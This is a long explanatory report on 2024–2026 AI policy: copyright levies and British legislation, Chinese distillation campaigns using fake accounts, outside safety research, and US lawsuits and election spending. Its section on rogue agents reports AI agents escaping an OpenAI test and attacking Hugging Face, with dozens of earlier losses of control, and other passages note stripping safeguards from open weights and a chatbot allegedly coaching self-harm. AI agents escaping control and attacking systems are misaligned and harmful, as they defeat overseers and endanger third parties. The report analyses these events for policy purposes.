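In 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, proposed a different way to settle the copyright dispute. Companies selling AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, would pay a share of their revenue into a European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector. Mistral suggested 1 to 1.5 percent, TPI Media Group reported. In return, developers would no longer be liable for training on publicly available web material, though they could still sign separate deals with copyright owners.

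This would turn copyright in training data into what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule, with a public body setting the price. It would avoid the problem that made Meta's attempt to license books fail, because nobody would have to find and bargain with each author.

Developers would gain most. The levy would be €10 million to €15 million for every €1 billion of revenue. At the higher rate, a company would need $100 billion in revenue before a year's payment equaled Anthropic's settlement with authors. Mistral had a particular interest in the legal protection because the French news site Mediapart had accused it a month earlier of training on *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral answered that it respects opt-outs but that popular books are copied online so often that they are hard to exclude completely. Mistral's larger American competitors would also pay most of the levy.

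The levy would favor creators who apply for grants over those whose work the developers copied. An American novelist whose books were used to train a model might get nothing from a fund for European culture, and a European novelist would lose the power to refuse such use. A small start-up would do better than under a licensing system, because it would owe little until it had sales. The levy would not affect the safety duties, except that developers might have less reason to fight over the AI Act's training-data summary once they no longer feared lawsuits.

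### Britain promises a frontier AI bill

Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That month the new government told Parliament it would seek to legislate. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence.

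A month later the government proposed letting AI companies mine text and data commercially without permission unless the owner opted out, much as in the EU. British law allows mining without permission only for noncommercial research. The technology industry wanted the proposed exception or a broader one and warned that developers would otherwise train their models abroad. Universities and libraries complained that the existing research exception was too narrow for scientific work with companies.

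Creators campaigned against the proposal. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of recordings of empty studios, and national newspapers ran the same protest on their front pages. In May, Elton John, Paul McCartney and hundreds of others signed a letter to the prime minister. The campaigners also had economic weight, since the creative industries employ 2.4 million people in Britain and the AI sector employs 86,000, according to a House of Lords committee.

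Their leader in Parliament was Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the Lords best known there for her work on children's safety online. She attached amendments to a government data-sharing bill. The version that the Lords passed by 272 votes to 125 on May 12, 2025 would have made developers disclose which copyrighted works they used. It did not mention dangerous capabilities. The House of Commons, where Labour had a large majority, kept removing her amendments, and the Lords kept sending back new ones until they gave way in June. The final act required the government only to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

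### Did copyright delay the safety bill?

The sequence of events allows a rough test:

| Date | Frontier AI bill | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Government promises to legislate | No proposal yet |
| December 2024 | Still unpublished | Government proposes the opt-out |
| February 2025 | Ministers postpone it | Creators' campaign grows |
| June 2025 | Ministers plan one bill for safety and copyright | Kidron's amendments fail |
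| March 2026 | Still no bill | Government drops the opt-out |

The first postponement had another cause. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kidron's largest victories in the Lords came three months later.

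Copyright probably contributed to the second delay. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill covering both AI safety and copyright, which was at least a year away. Safety legislation then had to wait for the copyright report, which was not due until March 2026. Ministers also had a tactical reason to wait, because peers had just used a data bill to force repeated votes on AI training and could have done the same with any AI bill.

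However, the government chose to combine copyright and safety, which the creators' demands did not require. Kidron's disclosure clause could have become law in the data bill, leaving fewer copyright questions for an AI bill. The EU had passed a single statute covering both subjects. Ministers also did not bring the safety bill forward when they dropped the opt-out in March 2026, which suggests that copyright was not the only obstacle.

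The March report described the evidence on how copyright affects AI in Britain as "limited and uncertain" and left the law as it was. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, then asked for the disclosure duty that Kidron had wanted. The government replied on August 27 that it was still considering what developers could reasonably provide, and that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable.

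British creators thus kept a right to refuse that, as Getty found in London, they can seldom use against a developer that trains abroad.

In December 2026, Britain's problem with frontier models is the reverse of the EU's. Its AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many as the EU's safety unit had before the summer, and developers let it test their models. But it has no legal power to demand access or to stop a release if a test goes badly.

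## AI companies claim ownership against copying, 2025 to 2026

While authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI and Anthropic for copying their work, both companies were accusing Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American law gives a developer weak rights over its model's outputs. The two companies took their complaint to Congress, and by September 2026 three federal security agencies had adopted it.

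### How distillation works

A developer can distill a model without seeing its weights. It sends the stronger model thousands of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

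Distillation teaches the weaker model selected skills of the stronger one, but not all of them, and the weaker model's developer still needs a lot of computing power. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

### Who owns a chatbot's answer

Copyright gives little help to a developer whose model a competitor has distilled. A federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author, and the U.S. Copyright Office thinks that writing a prompt alone usually doesn't make someone the author of the result. Many chatbot answers therefore have no copyright owner. Even if an answer did qualify, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would assign the company's rights in it to the user, who in this case is the distiller.

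Contract law fits better, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. But a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and copyright law may override it. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's use of books, dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had scraped its users' posts. He reasoned that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system over posts it did not own. A court might apply the same reasoning to AI outputs that nobody owns.

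Trade secret law allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) but forbids obtaining a secret by deceit. An answer that any customer can get is hardly secret. The most useful precedent for an AI developer is probably a 2020 decision by an appeals court in Atlanta, which held that a competitor might have stolen an insurance database by using software to collect millions of quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free.

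The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids access to a computer without authorization. Judges have been reluctant to apply it to people who merely break a website's rules, but a company that returns under false names after the owner has blocked it would have a weaker defense. This helps explain why developers emphasize fake accounts in their reports. A developer that won in an American court would still find it hard to collect the judgment in China.

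### The accusations

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Few details |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 fake accounts |
| April 2026 | White House | Unnamed, mostly Chinese entities | General description of methods |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 fake accounts |
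| July 2026 | White House | Moonshot | General description of methods |
| September 2026 | Three US security agencies | Six Chinese companies | Lists of models and skills copied |

OpenAI was the first to complain about copying, days after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best at a much lower price. A year later, Defense One (2026) reported, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models through "new, obfuscated methods."

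Anthropic has published the most detail. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies it accused in February 2026 allegedly got access through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

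The Alibaba campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. Anthropic could recognize the campaign only by comparing many accounts. According to ThePrint, in September Anthropic named more Chinese companies, including Xiaomi, and said it had disrupted seven labs in all.

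The same month, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

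*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington had called the White House's accusations "pure slander." In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, which it is, but that does not explain the fake accounts. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

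### How much does distillation explain?

The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic's figures do not settle this. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1 percent of the total it reported that February. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.01 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek trained its V3 model on. But a model can learn a great deal from a few thousand well-chosen answers late in training, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

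The advisory is worded confidently, but some of its details are unreliable. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. Later versions of V3 and R1 could explain that, but three of the twelve (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. The models that Moonshot supposedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a license that lets anyone build on it. These problems do not refute the main accusation, which agrees with what the developers found separately.

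Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular lab relies on distillation. Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published in October 2026, estimated that the company's new defenses had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If other American developers achieve the same and Chinese models still keep pace, distillation cannot have been the core of their progress.

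### From a commercial complaint to a security threat

In January 2025 OpenAI mainly defended its intellectual property and terms of use. Anthropic put national security first in its February 2026 report, warning that copied abilities could reach foreign armies and intelligence services. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the White House issued its memo the next day.

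The bill's title comes from property law, but its penalties come from national security law. The government would publish a list of "attackers" and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to foreign companies. The president could also freeze their American assets. A developer would not have to prove in court that it owned anything, and the government could rely on classified evidence.

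Developers have the most to gain. They would get public help enforcing a claim that might fail in court, and competitors would find it harder to offer similar models at a fraction of the price. The developers also supplied much of the evidence, and Just Security notes that the debate had so far depended on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied.

Supporters of export controls on chips gained a response to the view that China's progress proved the controls were failing. Anthropic, which supports the controls, said that this progress depended "in significant part" on American models and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Reuters concluded that distillation could instead undercut the controls by giving Chinese developers another way to get the same abilities. Both can be true, because distillation reduces the need for computing power without eliminating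 it.

Distillation attacks became a new subject for the security agencies. In October, members of Congress from both parties proposed having a federal standards agency write guidance on these attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

The US government had imposed few penalties by then. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had added no company to the Entity List over distillation. The theft bill was still pending in mid-November. So far, the developers' own filters have protected their models more than any law has.

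### Does copying strip away safeguards?

Anthropic argues that a copied model has the original's dangerous abilities without its protections, and there are good technical reasons to expect this. A model trained on the original's expert answers about software flaws learns to find such flaws. But some of the original's protections are separate programs that screen conversations, and training on its answers does not copy them. Whoever is copying the model can also remove every refusal from the training data.

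The most worrying case is Zhipu, which Anthropic says distilled American models' cyber capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China say in a joint report that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu published the weights, and the committees estimate that anyone could remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

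That last danger comes from publishing the weights. It would be the same if Zhipu had developed every ability itself, and people can strip the safeguards from American open models too. The report also describes break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker using a DeepSeek model. The break-ins show that criminals use Chinese open models, but not that distillation gave the model the abilities they needed. A ban on distillation could delay dangerous open models. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the delay would give American companies time to develop their own models more safely, though the theft bill would not require them to use the time that way.

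The White House also stretched the idea of a safeguard to include political neutrality, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its April memo warned that copying could remove protections that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking," according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Restrictions could also protect the largest American developers from competition. The House report found that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model competes with them on price and performance. The report recommends building one, but until one exists, sanctions would leave many businesses paying more for closed models. Just Security also warns of hard questions for companies that have built products on Chinese models, and of costs for cloud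 providers that would have to screen customers.

The developers' terms also restrict Americans. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train a small open model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. They barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. A small American lab that follows these terms is therefore at a disadvantage to a Chinese lab that ignores them.

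### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics argue in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) that developers built their own models largely from other people's work, "almost entirely without consent or compensation." In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms, much as Anthropic now accuses Chinese companies of breaching its own. Anthropic disputed Reddit's claims and moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law governed them. A distiller could use that argument against Anthropic if Anthropic ever sued it for breach of contract.

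Developers mainly answer that distillers lie to get access. Anthropic stresses fake accounts and regional restrictions, and Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote the April memo, distinguished "covert" campaigns from legitimate distillation. But this distinction does not help a company that took books from pirate sites, as Anthropic did.

A stronger answer is that a distiller copies a model in order to replace it, while a chatbot trained on novels does much more than write novels. Ross Intelligence lost its case over Westlaw's headnotes partly because it was building a direct competitor. But the same reasoning favors the New York Times if readers ask a chatbot for the news instead of reading the paper. Authors who think all training requires permission should, to be consistent, object to distillation too. They can reply that a chatbot's answer, unlike a novel, has no human author.

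### Outside safety research

Developers' terms commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards. Independent researchers may need to do so to test whether the safeguards work, and they risk losing their accounts. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who do such research in good faith and report what they find. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter in support.

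Researchers also worried about the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. An existing exemption covered research on security flaws, but did not clearly cover research on bias or other harmful outputs. In October 2024 the Librarian refused to grant an exemption for such research on AI. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but found that the companies' control over accounts obstructed it, rather than the ban on breaking locks. The refusal left researchers dependent on the companies' permission. The next decision is due in 2027.

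Defenses against distillation may make this research harder. Safety researchers often send thousands of similar prompts from several accounts, as distillers do. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research because distillers had exploited them. The three agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" answers to suspected distillers. If a filter wrongly flags a researcher as a distiller, the researcher could receive altered answers and unknowingly publish false results.

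Companies have good reason to check users' identities, since someone who claims to be testing safeguards may be trying to defeat them. Companies could verify researchers in advance and give them unaltered answers. Europe's Code of Practice already calls for outside evaluators, but no U.S. federal law requires them.

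## Rogue agents, lost jobs and the US elections of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI relied mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests. In July, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The agents reached five customer datasets. Nobody was hurt, but the attack gave state officials an actual incident to investigate.

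Worries about jobs and anger over data centers made AI an issue in the congressional elections, and the industry spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence them.

### California sues OpenAI

State attorneys general responded to the break-in within weeks. On August 3, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama sent the company a subpoena later that month. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called the incident a "data breach," a term from privacy law, although data loss was a small part of what happened.

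California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, deliberately tested them without the safeguards it builds into released models, and told the public that it strictly controlled the tests. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction that obscures the company's responsibility.

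OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

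An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may be a reason to sue them too, but it does not make OpenAI's tests safe.

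### A safety claim without an owner

An author who sues over training data has to show that she owns a copyright, but Bonta sued on behalf of the people of California and does not have to show that an owner was injured. Hugging Face could have brought its own claim over the intrusion into its servers, but that would have protected only Hugging Face.

To prove deception, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone believed them and lost money. A developer that makes more promises about safety is therefore easier to sue, which might tempt companies to promise less. SB 53 limits that temptation by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

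Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road, and lets a judge order the defendant to remove a continuing danger. Bonta argues that any service that depends on a computer or internet connection could be at risk if OpenAI loses control again. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the company's experiments. The public is in the same position as the polluter's neighbors, whom Calabresi and Melamed thought too numerous to bargain.

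OpenAI can answer that the agents violated the rights of one company, not of the public, and that the danger ended when OpenAI changed its testing. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from older homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it did not think nuisance law covered the sale of a lawful product.

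The penalties depend almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total would be at most $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents is one violation, but could reach $5 billion if each of a million misled users counts as one. Bonta also wants restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

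A court order could matter more than the money. SB 53 would not have helped much, because the break-in fell far short of its definition of a catastrophe. Bonta might use older laws to get a judge to impose testing rules closer to those in the vetoed SB 1047. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and a court has no engineers to check whether the company obeys.

*Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) compares the case with California's treatment of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In November the state's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's cars off freeways, effective immediately, after a series of traffic violations. California could act that fast because driverless cars need its permission to operate. No agency issues permits for AI agents, so Bonta had to sue and may wait years for a ruling.

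### Nonprofits sue five developers

Four days before Bonta filed his suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, want a court order rather than damages.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike Bonta, have been able to use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. Even a private suit about human extinction therefore has to show a financial loss. California's Supreme Court eased the rule in 2023 by holding that an organization may qualify if it diverts staff time to counter the practice it objects to.

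In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Critics in 2023 had called such statements marketing, but the nonprofits treat them as admissions that the companies knew the risk. The companies can fairly answer that a developer that publicly warns of a danger is not hiding it, and that a forecast of disaster does not prove that its current conduct is unlawful.

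### Most state suits concern children and consumers

Other states were suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT does to its users. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman on June 1 for deception, negligence, public nuisance and other claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. Boone reports that they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

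Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that many of these states' claims echo those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Seven of the attorneys general are Republicans and the eighth, Arizona's, is a Democrat, as is Bonta. More states had gone to court over child safety than over loss of control, even after the Hugging Face attack.

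### The dispute over lost jobs

Economists disagreed about whether AI was already eliminating white-collar jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations.

The timing is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of the decline. The decline began in late 2022, at about the time ChatGPT was released and before most companies could have reorganized around it. Interest rates had risen steeply that year, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

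Also in 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no visible disruption in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release. Both studies can be right, because young programmers and customer-service workers are too small a group to change the whole labor market. Agents have also become much more capable since the two studies.

If AI reduces hiring instead of causing layoffs, the usual tools of labor law work badly. A union can bargain for its members and an employee can contest a dismissal, but a graduate who is never hired has no union or employment contract.

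In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. The next month Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs and unfilled positions caused by AI. The AFL-CIO began a campaign for state laws that would give workers more say over AI in the workplace.

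The measures that passed were much narrower. A 2024 New York law stops state agencies from using automated systems to displace their employees. In 2025 New York added a box to the form that employers file before mass layoffs, so they could report whether AI or automation was a cause. For most of the following year, no company ticked it. Employers may have had other reasons for the layoffs or been unwilling to admit this one. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, which protects therapists' work, but legislators defended the law mainly as protection for patients.

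None of these laws stops a private company from leaving office jobs unfilled and using software instead. As in California and the EU, measures that would have cost many employers money made the least progress.

### The industry's campaign money

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Companies do not have to report AI lobbying separately, so Meta's total also includes lobbying on other subjects, such as social media.

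The industry used super PACs to spend on elections. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, was founded in August 2025. The Next Web (2026) names Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as funders. The group wants a single national framework that overrides state AI laws, while its rival, Public First, supports tighter regulation.

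| Spender | Main backers | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz | Over $140 million | Raised by April 2026, by its own count |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million | Planned for the 2026 elections |
| Public First's affiliates | Donors include Dario Amodei | $16.6 million | Spent on congressional races by June 2026 |
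| Meta | Own funds | About $26 million | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Own funds | About $3 million each | Federal lobbying in 2025 |

The figure for Leading the Future comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the one for Meta's super PACs from the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and the one for Public First from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The amounts are not directly comparable, because a group can raise money without spending it. Record labels, publishers and authors had no campaign network of this size and relied on lobbying and the courts.

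AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July, according to WYSU (2026), which cites OpenSecrets. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million for the whole election. Cryptocurrency groups account for $170 million of that, leaving about $80 million for AI groups.

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it go to elections, and Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The condition has limited effect because a nonprofit that receives money for policy work can use its other donations for politics. Molly White told Michigan Public that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and still prefer ones that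 suit it better than they suit its competitors.

Voters could not easily see who was paying. The super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

### Advertisements that left out AI

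American Mission, a Leading the Future affiliate, ran an advertisement promoting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior." The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement did not mention AI and referred only to technology investment that would "defeat China." Leading the Future's spokesman has said the network wants AI policy made at the federal level, a position that would probably have excited few Republican primary voters.

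In New York, an affiliate of Leading the Future ran an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the Democratic state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, for his past work for Palantir, a software company that has contracts with immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. The advertisement was a sensible way to turn Democrats against Bores, but it did not indicate that his AI safety bill was the reason for the campaign.

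Public First's affiliates also chose names that do not mention AI. One for Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans Defending Our Values. Both sides evidently thought voters would respond better to jobs, immigration or party loyalty than to a dispute over who should regulate frontier models. This is consistent with the message experiments in which extinction ranked last.

### Did AI move votes?

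*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, the result Leading the Future wanted. It is unclear how much the group's spending contributed, because Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, and Public First's spending on the other side may have canceled out part of the attack. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

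After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in the bank. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI they had never asked for.

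Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. The AI groups' biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they had backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

Public First had an obvious interest in that reading. The losses are also weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, since Republicans were losing across the country and the advertisements seldom mentioned AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side cryptocurrency and AI groups supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, but most of the groups' money came from cryptocurrency. Win rates are just as misleading when the industry quotes them, because a group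 can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates in safe seats.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. The newsletter Transformer judged instead that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer's view fits better with Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), which reported in the summer that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone. A new data center can raise electricity bills in one district and go unnoticed in the next, so data centers should affect local races most.

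Opposition to data centers also fits none of the four framings well. Opponents complain about power, water and land, not about stolen books or dangerous models. A company could meet all these objections by building somewhere else, without making its models any safer.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Several groups had tried to agree on common demands before the elections. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped organize the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which appeared in March 2026. Its signers included Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and union and religious leaders.

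The declaration describes a "race to replace" people, first as workers and then as decision-makers. That phrase joins the labor framing to the fear of losing control, since both become stages of one process. The signers called for:

- the same conditional ban on superintelligence as in the institute's letter of October 2025
- a way to switch off powerful systems, and a ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown
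- tests of chatbots for children before release, for risks such as suicidal thoughts and emotional manipulation
- legal liability for AI companies

Tegmark expected that if Congress required tests before companies could sell chatbots to children, it would be easier to extend the requirement to other dangers. This is plausible, since an agency that tests chatbots would have staff and legal powers that it could later use for frontier models. But legislators could also pass the children's rules and consider the matter settled.

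Hundreds of artists, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, had made a separate demand in January. They signed a statement, "Stealing Isn't Innovation," which asked AI companies to license the works they use. Meeting that demand would not prevent a company from building superintelligence.

The groups have since acted together only in part. Consumer, child-safety and AI safety groups together brought the November lawsuit against five developers, which was mainly about catastrophic risk, but no union or creators' organization was among the plaintiffs. The entertainment unions had filed their brief supporting the New York Times in a copyright case a month earlier. Child-safety groups have also dealt with AI companies on their own. In January, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, which had proposed rival California ballot measures on children's use of chatbots, agreed on a joint one.

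### The Congress of 2027

The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But Democrats lack the votes to override a veto by themselves, so any law would need President Trump's consent or Republican votes to override him. Trump has wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, and Democrats may have to decide how much of that to accept in return for federal safety rules.

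Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so it could question OpenAI about its 80 losses of control long before Bonta's case reaches trial. By seniority, Maria Cantwell, who led the Democrats' fight against the moratorium, would take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Ted Cruz. Sanders would lead the committee responsible for labor and could hold hearings on his tax and on AI's effect on jobs.
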